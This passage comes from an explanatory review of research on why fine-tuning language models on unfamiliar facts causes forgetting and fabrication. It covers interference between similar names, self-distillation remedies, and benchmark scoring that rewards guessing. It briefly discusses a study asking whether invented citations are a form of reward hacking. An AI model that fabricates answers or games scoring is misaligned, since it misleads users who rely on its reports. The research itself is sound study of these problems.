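Blind guessing is what a model does with questions it can't answer, so it doesn't explain why a model would start to fail on questions it could answer before. This is the main objection to the habit account as an explanation of the forgetting in PaLM 2-S. A good stored answer has a lower loss than any blind guess, so the derivation predicts that the model will keep using it.

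Kaplan and colleagues argue that if fine-tuning harms a model by teaching it to answer without knowing, similar harm should follow whenever the data contain unknown facts, whatever the new names look like. Yet fine-tuning on invented places with random codes for names caused almost no forgetting.

The timing is also a problem for this view. A model gains from a blind guess only until it can tell the training examples apart. Once it has memorised that a particular village is in Peru, it can do better than 20%. So the habit should form early, as it apparently did when Llama-3.1 stopped refusing after ten examples. PaLM 2-S, however, lost its known facts late, while it was memorising individual answers, a kind of learning Goldberg had called harmless.

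Defenders of the habit account can reply that it does not concern forgetting, which is all that Kaplan and colleagues measured. A model could become much more likely to invent biographies when asked about people absent from its training data, without any change in their measure. Becker and colleagues studied this kind of question, and refusals almost disappeared in their results. Defenders can also say that a model may learn a separate habit for strings that look like codes, and so never apply it to questions about Milan.

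A stronger reply is that the habit also explains part of the forgetting. The model may still have the facts but have learned to answer without using them. *From Parameters to Prompts* (2025) offers some support, finding that a few solved examples in the prompt can narrow the accuracy gap between models fine-tuned on unknown facts and models fine-tuned on known ones. Examples in a prompt don't change a model's weights, so the model must still have been able to produce at least some of the missing answers. Kaplan and colleagues themselves allow that fine-tuning may have impaired the recall of some facts without erasing them.

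But poor recall may not be a habit. Learning new facts could make an old one harder to retrieve, just as it could overwrite it, and a helpful prompt might compensate for either problem. Anyone making this reply also has to explain why a habit of ignoring stored facts would depend so heavily on the names in the new ones. The evidence for a habit is much stronger for fabrication, where changing the answers to unfamiliar questions changed the models' behavior.

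## The view that new facts damage stored ones

The damage explanation works better for facts that a model knew before fine-tuning but gets wrong afterwards. Kaplan and colleagues make the strongest case for it.

### What the models lost

Their main model was Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and they repeated the central runs on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took four kinds of question from EntityQuestions (which country a place is in, what a country's capital is, and the language and country of origin of an artwork) and sorted them with SliCK. They fine-tuned on an equal mix of HighlyKnown and Unknown facts and tested on HighlyKnown facts that were not in the training data.

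In the first few epochs the small model learned the format and answered about 93% of the test questions. As it memorised the Unknown answers, its score fell to 78%. By then it could reproduce 94.6% of the Unknown answers. The same model fine-tuned without the Unknown facts finished at 95.8%. The two larger models ended at 85–86% with the Unknown facts and 95–97% without them. Gekhman and colleagues had found the same pattern in PaLM 2.

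Accuracy fell more on the less secure MaybeKnown facts, from about 64% to 43% in the small model and by 18 to 19 points in the larger ones. But accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions was higher after training on the mix (about 14%) than after training on HighlyKnown facts alone (4–5%), which damage can't explain. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training only on easily recalled facts makes the harder ones less accessible.

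### Lack of room, imitation or overlap

Kaplan and colleagues set out three possible causes of the loss.

- **Capacity.** The model runs short of room, so each new fact should cost about the same whatever it concerns, and the total should climb with the number of facts.
- **Behaviour cloning.** The model learns to answer without knowledge, so the cost should depend on whether the facts are unknown.
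- **Interference.** New facts disturb old ones that the model represents in a similar way, so the cost should depend on the resemblance between their subjects.

To separate them, the team used a single question, which country a place is in, and invented the places. They made some names by cutting real ones into tokens and recombining the pieces, so Bergamo and Pasadena became "Bergadena". They gave other places random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They assigned each place a real country, using each country about equally often, and kept the wording and training settings the same. The sets ranged from a thousand to a million places.

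With a million recombined names, the model lost 39 points on the real places it had known. With identifiers, it lost between 0 and 4 points at every size. It learned all the new facts in both cases.

This is evidence against a lack of capacity as the cause, because the model stored a million identifiers and their countries with almost no loss of the old facts. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) also finds that spare capacity doesn't guarantee retention, and that forgetting still depends on the path the optimiser takes to the new weights. The identifier result also counts against behaviour cloning as the cause, since both kinds of place were equally unknown to the model.

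Changing the country names made little difference. The team repeated the million-place runs with invented country names, and again with codes in place of countries. Recombined place names caused a drop of 38 to 41 points with every type of answer, while identifiers caused a drop of 4.

To test whether a model treats anything that looks like a code as a separate task, the team built two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of a recombined name with pieces of identifier. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how closely the base model's representations of each kind resembled its representations of real cities. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They then trained on 10,000 places of each kind.

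| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Points lost on known places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Recombined, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Recombined, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Recombined | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The loss rises step by step with the similarity, which a simple switch between "place" and "code" wouldn't produce. It also rises much faster than the similarity, since the identifiers already have a similarity of 0.45, yet recombined names do almost five times as much harm as identifiers. Some of that 0.45 may come from features that any name in the same question would share, so that part may be of little use in predicting which old facts are at risk.

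*The Price of Meaning* (2026) reports a related effect, in which Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on factual questions fell from 100% to 11.3% as similar facts became denser in the training data.

### How one fact disturbs another

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research on how a model recalls a fact about a person. An early attention layer, which moves information between tokens, gathers the parts of the name at its last token. Feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, then act as a lookup table and add what the model has stored under that name. A late attention layer passes the relevant item to the point where the answer begins. In the paper's own experiments on invented biographies, fine-tuning on new people quickly corrupted the associations in the feed-forward layers.

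Kaplan and colleagues compress all of this into one matrix. Each subject $x$ has a key $k_x$, the vector that represents it inside the model, and each possible answer $y$ has a vector $u_y$. If $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$, the memory and the score it gives to answer $y$ are

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^\top, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x.$$

The model answers with whichever $y$ scores highest. If all the keys were at right angles, a question about Milan would retrieve only Milan's country. But similar names have similar keys, so the question also retrieves a little of what is stored for names similar to Milan.

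Now fine-tune on a new subject $j$ with the answer $a$. Suppose the model currently gives each answer $y$ the probability $p_y$. The slope of the loss with respect to the score of $y$ is $p_y - 1$ for the correct answer and $p_y$ for every other. One training step therefore raises the correct answer and lowers the others in proportion to how likely the model thought them. With a step of size $\eta$, the memory changes by

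$$\Delta W = \eta\,\Big(u_a - \sum_y p_y u_y\Big)\,k_j^\top.$$

The old subject $h$ took no part in this step, but its scores come from the same matrix. The score of answer $y$ for $h$ changes by

$$u_y^\top \Delta W\, k_h = \eta\;\, u_y^\top\Big(u_a - \sum_{y'} p_{y'} u_{y'}\Big)\;\cdot\; k_j^\top k_h .$$

The final factor, $k_j^\top k_h$, is the overlap between the two keys, and it is the only part of the formula that depends on the old subject. So the new answer and the model's current predictions determine the direction and strength of the change, and the overlap determines how much of it reaches each old fact.

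For example, suppose the model scores Italy at 3 and Greece at 1 when asked about Milan. When asked about Bergadena, it gives Italy a probability of 60%, Peru 30% and Greece 10%. Suppose also that the answer vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and that $\eta$ is 1. One training step on the claim that Bergadena is in Greece then raises Greece's score for Bergadena by $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$ and lowers Italy's by 0.6. The scores for Milan change by the same amounts multiplied by Milan's overlap with Bergadena.

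| Milan's scores | Overlap with Milan | Italy | Greece | Italy's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | | 3.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| After a step on Bergadena | 0.7 | 2.58 | 1.63 | 0.95 |
| After a step on an identifier instead | 0.1 | 2.94 | 1.09 | 1.85 |

A second push like Bergadena's would put Greece ahead by 0.10, and the model would then output Greece as the country Milan is in. With identifiers, it would take fourteen pushes to produce this error.

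Real training sets spread the new places over many countries, so most of the pushes on Milan cancel. The remainder behaves like a random walk. Its typical size grows with the square root of $S_h$, the sum of the squared overlaps between Milan and all the new subjects. If $m_h$ is the lead of the correct answer before fine-tuning and $d$ is the number of dimensions, Kaplan and colleagues estimate the chance of losing the fact as

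$$\Pr(\text{forget } h) \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right),$$

where $g$ is a decreasing function. Going from a thousand new places to a million makes the random walk about 32 times as large, but if the overlaps are tiny the result can still be too small to overturn a lead. Facts with a narrow lead should go first, which fits the heavier losses on MaybeKnown questions.

Kaplan and colleagues use the formula only to predict which conditions will lose more than others, and it is too simplified to support much more. It represents a whole network as one matrix. The proof assumes that no two new facts share an answer, but in the experiment thousands of places share each country. It also assumes that the keys stay fixed.

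In the real model, the keys moved during fine-tuning. The team tracked the representations of known places at the middle layer. By the end of the first epoch, these had shifted by about 5% in cosine terms, whichever kind of name the model was learning. The shift stayed there with identifiers but grew to about 11% with recombined names. The representations also moved relative to one another and ended up further from those of the new places. So overlap predicts where the damage occurs, but the damage probably includes changes to the keys that the derivation leaves out.

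### Keeping new facts out, or letting them in safely

If learning new facts causes the loss, a developer who only wants to teach a format can try to prevent the model from learning any. Kaplan and colleagues did this by freezing the feed-forward layers and training only the attention layers. They also adapted self-distillation for developers who do want the model to learn new facts. The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B on the real EntityQuestions facts.

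| Training method | Unknown training facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Training only the attention layers protected old facts because the model learned almost no new ones. It still learned to answer in the right format, and reproduced 94.6% of the known training examples. There seems to be nothing else special about attention. When the team trained different parts of the feed-forward layers, the model also lost more old facts when it learned more new ones. Training one part taught it 8.6% of the new facts and left held-out accuracy at 91.8%, while training another taught it 24.2% and left accuracy at 88.3%.

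Self-distillation starts with a frozen copy of the model, taken after the first epoch. From then on, training adds a penalty whenever the model's probabilities differ from the copy's. Leaving out a setting that sharpens both distributions, the loss becomes

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{copy}} \,\|\, p_{\text{model}}).$$

The first term still trains the model to give the new answers, and the second discourages other changes. The results depend on when the copy is made. A copy of the base model, which hasn't yet learned the question format, slowed the learning of new facts and gave the worst retention of any starting point tried.

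With this penalty, the loss on known facts fell from 15 points to about 2. The derivation suggests that this is because the harm consists of changes to the scores of competing answers, which the penalty acts on directly. A penalty on changes to the weights treats all changes of the same size alike, whether or not they alter the answer for Milan. In a test with 10,000 recombined names, the loss with a weight penalty was about 10 points, the same as with ordinary fine-tuning.

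In further tests, the team applied the self-distillation penalty to only 76 tokens at each position. The loss fell to about 3 points when these were the copy's most likely tokens, but stayed at about 10 when they were chosen at random. The most likely tokens are the plausible rival answers, which are the source of the damage according to the derivation. Self-distillation also held the shift in the known places' representations at about 5%, as low as with identifiers. The penalty applies only to training examples, but it also protects what the model knows about Milan, which is not in the training data, presumably through the same overlap that would otherwise have caused the harm.

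Ordinary instruction data contain far fewer bare facts. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same small model for five epochs on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and model-written answers from Stanford. They tested it on 229 held-out questions that the base model could reliably answer. The model's score fell by 7.4 points with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training.

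These losses are smaller than they look, because the team measured all three from 86.9%, the best score in any run, which ordinary fine-tuning reached after its third epoch. The base model had scored only 82.1% on the same test. Ordinary fine-tuning finished 2.6 points below that, about six questions, and both remedies finished above it. Self-distillation did not clearly reduce answer quality in a separate comparison, where a judge model preferred its answers to the reference answers 52.3% of the time, compared with 50.5% for ordinary fine-tuning and 47.2% for attention-only training. Scores for the unchanged base model varied by two points between runs, so only the lower figure for attention-only training is even weak evidence of a real decline in quality.

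### Losing sight of the name

Dang and colleagues' experiments on fictional people suggest that fine-tuning affects a different part of recall, the model's attention to the person's name. Before a model answers a question about someone, its attention layers distribute a fixed total of weight over the earlier tokens. The team measured how much of that weight fell on the name. Fine-tuning on people who were not in the model's earlier training data reduced this share, even when the model was later asked about people it had already learned about. Larger reductions generally went with larger drops in accuracy.

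The team also measured how much known examples of the same type protect a model. They replaced between 5% and 100% of the examples of one type, such as birth years, with examples about unknown people. When they kept the rest of that type, accuracy declined slowly at first and fell sharply only once examples about unknown people dominated. When they deleted the rest, even a small number of unknown examples did severe harm. A few unknown facts can therefore do more damage when the training set has no known facts of the same type than many unknown facts do when mixed with known ones.

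The errors spread to questions with similar wording. Dang and colleagues trained models on reasoning tasks about unknown people, such as whether someone's birth year is an odd number, then tested them on rewritten versions of each task about people the models already knew. Some versions replaced "odd" with "even", which changes the meaning but little of the wording, while others kept the meaning and changed the wording, asking whether the year can "be classified under the category of odd values".

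| Test task compared with the training task | Share of tokens in common | Drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1.00 | 25.6% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 0.97 | 18.8% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 0.89 | 16.6% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 0.62 | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 0.52 | 5.9% |

Meaning made a difference of at most about two points, while wording made a difference of more than ten. The effect of wording may explain why training on reasoning about unknown people also hurt performance on short, plain questions, sometimes more than on other reasoning tasks. The short questions shared more of their words with the training text.

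The team's remedy, KnownPatch, is to put a little known material at the end of training. They first trained a model only on unknown people, then finished with known ones, who made up 5%, 10% or 20% of all the examples. They also trained a comparison model on the same examples in shuffled order. Putting the known people last worked much better than shuffling, even at 5%. At 20%, accuracy on the fictional people came close to that of a model trained entirely on known people, and accuracy on a separate set of real facts slightly exceeded it. Attention to the names also recovered.

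KnownPatch still helped when the late examples left out one type of question. For instance, a model whose only university examples were about unknown people got better at recalling the universities of people it knew after training on other attributes. Those later examples couldn't have taught it the missing universities, so the facts must have survived the earlier training in some form.

It is less certain that weaker attention to names causes the errors. To test this, Dang and colleagues added a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to what it had been before fine-tuning. Errors fell substantially, both on the affected type and on the real facts. But on the real facts, errors fell even though attention to the names dropped further than it had without the penalty. The team's explanation is that practice on known people normally raises attention to names, and the penalty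 suppressed this too. They may be right, but the penalty also restricted everything else the attention layers pass on, so the improvement can't be attributed to attention to names alone.

### One mechanism or two

In one respect these findings look like further cases of interference. Training on new examples changes parts of the model that old facts also depend on, and the harm spreads to facts that resemble the new examples. The wording of a question helps form the representation the model uses to look up the answer, so similarly worded questions could interfere with each other much as similar names do.

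But the experiments vary different things. Kaplan and colleagues kept the wording the same and changed the names, and the harm nearly vanished when the names were identifiers. If fine-tuning on unfamiliar names always taught a model to neglect names, a million identifiers should have done so too. The known places in the training sets may have prevented this, since Dang and colleagues found that known examples of the same type protect considerably against the harm. But recombined names did great harm despite that protection, so weakened attention to names is unlikely to be the main cause of the harm in that case.

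Two mechanisms are most likely involved. A fact can become hard to find because the model makes less use of the name in the question, and its stored association can shift because the model has learned something similar. Known examples quickly repair the first problem, but the KnownPatch results don't show that they repair the second.

The first mechanism also resembles the blind guess. A stranger's name doesn't help a model predict a birth year until the model has memorised that person, so ignoring names early in training does little harm to its predictions. Zucchet and colleagues saw a similar stage in small models trained from scratch. The models first learned which answers were common overall, with little attention to names, and attention to names grew before they learned about individuals. This reading doesn't easily explain the later epochs, though, because the loss that Dang and colleagues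 measured persisted after their model had memorised nearly all the new people and names had become useful again.

### Hidden facts and eroded ones

KnownPatch needed known examples to restore old facts, but Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found conditions in which old facts partly return without them. They trained a small network on two groups of 2,000 invented people. They split the possible answers for each attribute, such as city or employer, in half and used a different half for each group. They then fine-tuned the network on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second group's half. Recall of the first group collapsed before the network had learned the new facts. It then partly recovered, although nobody from that group reappeared in training, before starting a slow decline.

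The explanation extends the idea of overlapping keys. Questions about employers all resemble one another, so every key contains a shared part and a part specific to the person. At first, every new example requires the same correction, towards the second half of the answers. Training writes that correction into the shared part, which moves all the old facts in the same direction. The network now favours answers from the second half even for the first group, but the differences between the people in that group survive, so the facts are still there. Once the network has learned the new people individually, the common shift makes them harder to tell apart, because a normalisation step fixes the overall size of each representation. Training then removes the shift. Changes specific to single facts build up throughout and cause the final decline.

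Palit and colleagues found the same collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model, using 422 facts that it already knew. The model lost the old facts and then recovered them when it was taught about invented people with random employers and birthplaces, but it never recovered them by itself when it was taught the makers of real products. A car's name hints at its maker, so the shared shift stays useful and training does not undo it.

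They then removed the strongest direction from the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix. This restored most of the lost facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size restored none. Most of the facts that seemed erased in the run with real products, which is closer to ordinary fine-tuning data, were therefore still stored but inaccessible.

The losses that Kaplan and colleagues measured may be the more lasting kind. Their invented places were spread evenly over the same countries as the real ones, so there was no common correction to make. Palit and colleagues saw a slow decline rather than a collapse and recovery in the matching case, where new answers came from both halves. The known places in Kaplan and colleagues' model had also shifted relative to one another, as expected if the erosion were fact-specific. Applying the same edit to a model fine-tuned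 on names like Bergadena would test this directly.

Even when fine-tuning teaches nothing new, a model's behaviour can also change long before its representations do. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained networks on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of its rules. The networks soon stopped using the omitted rules in the sequences they generated. They could still interpret those rules in text they were given, and lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training, as random variation in the updates slowly moved the weights. A network trained on two languages and fine-tuned on one showed a similar delay.

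Long training can therefore gradually cause a model to lose unused knowledge, even without new facts. This probably contributed little to the losses in PaLM 2, because the control models trained for just as long and lost almost nothing.

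## The view that the error begins in pretraining and is kept by grading

The third explanation starts with errors that models make before any fine-tuning, such as the towns PaLM 2-S invented for Benedict. On this view, pretraining leaves models prone to filling gaps in their knowledge with plausible falsehoods, and developers fail to correct this because the tests they use to compare models reward guessing. If that is right, fine-tuning on unknown facts is only a secondary cause of fabrication.

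Kalai, Nachum and colleagues made the best-known case for this view in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which they revised for *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). In one example, they asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

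Pretraining is also imitation, on a far larger scale than fine-tuning. The writer of an obituary knows when the person was born, but the model is trained only on the text, where a date follows a name, and it lowers its loss by predicting a date there. Gao's argument about copying a better-informed demonstrator therefore applies well before fine-tuning begins. A developer who limited the fine-tuning answers to facts the model knows would still be starting from a model that supplies birth dates for people it has no information about.

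### From judging a statement to generating one

The proof connects writing text to a simpler task, telling valid statements from false ones. Let $V$ be the set of plausible texts that are valid and $E$ the set of plausible texts that contain an error. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors, which favours the model. They imagine a test in which half the items come from the training distribution and half are random members of $E$.

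Any language model can take this test. It accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above $1/|E|$, and otherwise rejects it. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the test it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and $\text{err}$ is the share of its own output that contains an error, then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The first correction is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The second, $\delta$, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and those texts' actual share of the training distribution. It is a weak measure of calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and real frequencies. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because if the two differed, scaling the model's probabilities for those texts up or down would lower the loss.

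The factor of two comes from the make-up of the test. A false text that the model accepts is only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice that share. True texts that make up a tenth of the training distribution are a twentieth of the test. If a calibrated model rejects them, about a tenth of its output will still be texts it rejects. Few of those texts are valid, so nearly all of that tenth is false.

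Suppose, for example, that a model has learned the birthdays of 800 out of 1,000 people, who are all equally likely to come up, and has no information about the other 200. The training text always states a date. Each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the first correction is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. The model rejects the right dates for the other 200 people, and those dates make up 10% of the test. The table compares three ways the model could respond when asked about these people.

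| Response about the 200 strangers | $\delta$ | Lowest error rate the theorem allows | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every date with equal probability | 0 | 19.5% | 19.9% |
| One arbitrary date, with certainty | about 20% | 0 | 19.9% |
| "I don't know" | 20% | 0 | 0 |

Only the first model is calibrated, and the theorem accounts for almost all of its errors. The third avoids errors by no longer matching its training text. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues call hallucination inevitable only for base models, and OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, rejects the claim that hallucination is inevitable.

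Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text would not eliminate the errors. If half the texts about the strangers replaced the date with "I don't know", a calibrated model would abstain half the time and invent a date the other half, so its error rate would still be about 10%.

Other theorists have asked whether the argument needs to assume calibration. *Innovation* (2026) cites a framework by Wu and colleagues in which hallucination is inevitable even without that assumption. This doesn't contradict the third row of the table, since a model that declines every hard question makes no errors. Such results depend on what a framework requires of a model besides avoiding falsehoods.

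### Facts that appear only once

Nobody can count the people a model has never read about, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how often they will come up. The share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next observation will be something new. In 2024, Kalai and Vempala used this to show that a calibrated model must hallucinate on arbitrary facts at a rate of at least about the share that appear once in training. Their version included neither questions nor abstentions. The later work adds both. If $N$ is the number of training examples, $sr$ the share whose question appears only once with an answer, and $|E_c|$ the number of wrong answers to question $c$, then with a probability of at least 99%,

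$$\text{err} \;\ge\; sr - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The guaranteed minimum for a calibrated model is lower because of correction terms, which matter more in small samples. It is about 8% with a million training examples and 18% with 100 million. A model could memorise the birthdays that appear once, so the errors may concern other people. The number of birthdays that appear once matters because it indicates how many others never appeared.

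The bound also explains why models rarely get national capitals wrong, since the training text repeats nearly all of them. It explains invented references much less well. Publishers, authors and citing papers repeat the details of a publication, so relatively few should appear only once, yet models are known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a poor substitute for a database of titles. That may be true, but it is a separate explanation, and the singleton bound doesn't predict how often such errors occur.

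### Confident errors without fine-tuning

The theorem sets a minimum error rate for a calibrated model, but real models can do worse. Without any fine-tuning or grading, Zucchet and colleagues trained small networks on biographies of 64,000 invented people and tested them on 16,000 people who never appeared in training.

For a person the model knows nothing about, the best response is again the blind guess, which here follows the overall frequencies of birthplaces, employers and so on. Early in training, the networks' loss on everyone was close to the loss from that guess. Once they began to learn facts about individuals, their loss on people they knew nothing about rose above that level. They had started to give particular wrong answers more probability than the overall frequencies justified.

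So overconfidence appeared together with knowledge, in networks that had not been trained on volunteers' answers or test scores. This is perhaps the best experimental evidence that fabrication can begin in pretraining. The networks were still less confident about people absent from their training data than about people in it, so their confidence gave some indication of what they hadn't learned. Zucchet and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that an unfamiliar name may retrieve what the network has stored under similar names, and that storing more people would make unfamiliar names harder to distinguish from familiar ones.

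The false confidence also seems to hinder later learning. Fine-tuning a network on new people first had to correct its wrong predictions about them. Its recall of the old people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new data reduced the final loss but didn't prevent the early drop. By contrast, a network trained on data in which 120,000 people appeared only rarely could recall about half their details, and fine-tuning on those people raised this to almost 70% without a rapid collapse. The experiments don't show how much of the collapse comes from false confidence and how much from overlap between old and new names.

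### Grading that rewards a guess

A developer could teach the model to abstain after pretraining, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed grade this way, and the tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit.

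The effect is visible on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost everything and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$. A model with probability $p$ of being right should answer only if

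$$p - L(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

To make a model abstain below a chosen confidence $t$, set the right-hand side equal to $t$ and solve for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, 75% a penalty of 3, and 90% a penalty of 9. The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for 75% as 2. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and every guess is worth making. Kang and colleagues' rewards of +2 and −3 are equivalent to a penalty of 1.5, which gives the same 60% threshold as before.

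Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess in an exam and decline to answer when errors are serious. They also want these penalties added to the main benchmarks, because developers can ignore a separate test of hallucination.

To show how accuracy scores discourage caution, they applied a simple check to four leading models. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table gives scores in percent, without and with the check.

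| Model | Accuracy | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy and raised every score that counted errors, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. Claude Opus 4.5 also lost accuracy by being cautious. Judging by the scores, it declined about a third of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the question included an instruction to make its best guess.

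This is good evidence that accuracy scores penalise caution, but not that they made these models guess, because the team didn't train any models. Benchmark scores are said to shape models indirectly, through the data and methods that developers choose to keep, and nobody has measured how strong that influence is.

One result also suggests that stating the incentive isn't enough. When the question included a penalty of 3 or 9, the models abstained more, but without the check all four still had negative scores, worse than if they had answered "I don't know" every time. They may have overestimated their chances of being right, or training may have left them with a tendency to answer, which an instruction only partly overrides.

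### What later training changes

If most of the tendency to fabricate came from pretraining, base models should already fabricate often. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared base models with fine-tuned versions from the same families, using 900 questions about law, science and medicine. On questions about real but obscure works, the estimated chance that a response contained an invented citation rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after the final stage of training. With three more models included, it rose from 8.1% to 44.8%.

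Most of the rise had already happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, when the odds of an invented citation across all the questions were ten times those of the base models. After training on people's preferences, they were 17 times those of the base models. Scoring alone does not easily explain this, though the answers used in fine-tuning may themselves reflect a preference for text that looks well sourced.

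The prompt mattered as well.

| Prompt | Base models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 9.0% | 34.2% |
| Asks for citations | 0.8% | 73.7% |

Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations gave about 45% in the fine-tuned models, so length explains only part of the increase. The fall in the base models is less certain, because one base model added later showed a rise.

A base model may invent few citations because it continues the text without responding to a request for sources, so a low rate doesn't show honesty. Naboulsi accepts that learning to follow instructions could explain the results. The study shows that how often users encounter invented citations depends heavily on training after the base model, but it didn't vary whether the fine-tuning answers contained known or unknown facts.

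Later training can also reduce fabrication. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used reinforcement learning with an all-or-nothing reward based on checking the model's text against retrieved documents. When writing biographies, the trained model made fewer claims but nearly as many correct ones. Its accuracy on PopQA, a test of factual recall, went from 20.2% to 20.6%, so the gain in reliability didn't come from a loss of factual recall.

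### The spread between current models

Leading models now differ enormously in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, measures this with a set of difficult factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

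Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort (the effort setting controls how much the model reasons before answering). Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in a November 2026 article, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

Differences in knowledge don't explain this spread. When the test appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Anthropic's model had the highest overall score because it guessed less, while OpenAI's and xAI's models ranked high because they knew more. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. The most accurate model on the current list, Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67 (correct answers minus wrong ones), so it answers about 12% wrong. That is more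 than half of the 21% it doesn't get right, which shows that a model can have a high rate but make few errors in total.

The spread can't be attributed to fine-tuning data alone, because the models also differ in pretraining, size, rewards and the instructions they receive. Their developers haven't published training runs that change one of these at a time. A single model's rate can also vary without any change in what it learned in fine-tuning. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. Each model's rate also covers a different set of questions, because each fails on different ones.

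A test with invented species avoids that last problem, since no model can know the answers. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models 200 made-up names and explicitly allowed them to answer "NA". The models invented answers for between 0.5% (GPT-5-nano) and 92% (Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct) of the names. All these models were pretrained on finite text, so that alone can't determine how often a finished model guesses.

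### Which stage supplies the reward

Some critics accept this explanation but doubt the proposed solution. Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* reports an argument by Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, that the proposed changes could sharply raise costs and that frequent admissions of ignorance could drive users away. If he is right, companies would have a reason to favour confident guesses even if every benchmark changed its scoring. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% nevertheless shows that a large developer can build a capable model that rarely guesses. Kalai and colleagues concede that users seldom state how serious an error would be, so a model still has to estimate this in ordinary use.

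The pretraining view and the habit account both treat a guess as the response that training rewards when a model lacks a fact. The best blind guess in fine-tuning and the calibrated guess in pretraining come from the same calculation, because both stages minimise the same kind of loss. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the joint work, Vempala (2025) adds that later training makes the problem worse by penalising "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

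The two accounts disagree about which stage supplies the reward that matters most. On the habit account, that reward comes from the answers in the fine-tuning set, so removing unknown facts from them should make a model abstain more. If the tendency comes from pretraining and persists because of scoring, that change should have little effect while the base model and the scoring stay the same. Becker and colleagues' experiment comes close to testing this. The base model stayed the same and no reward for accuracy was involved, yet removing the unknown claims made refusals far more common. Even allowing for the differences in answer length, this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning data have only a minor effect.

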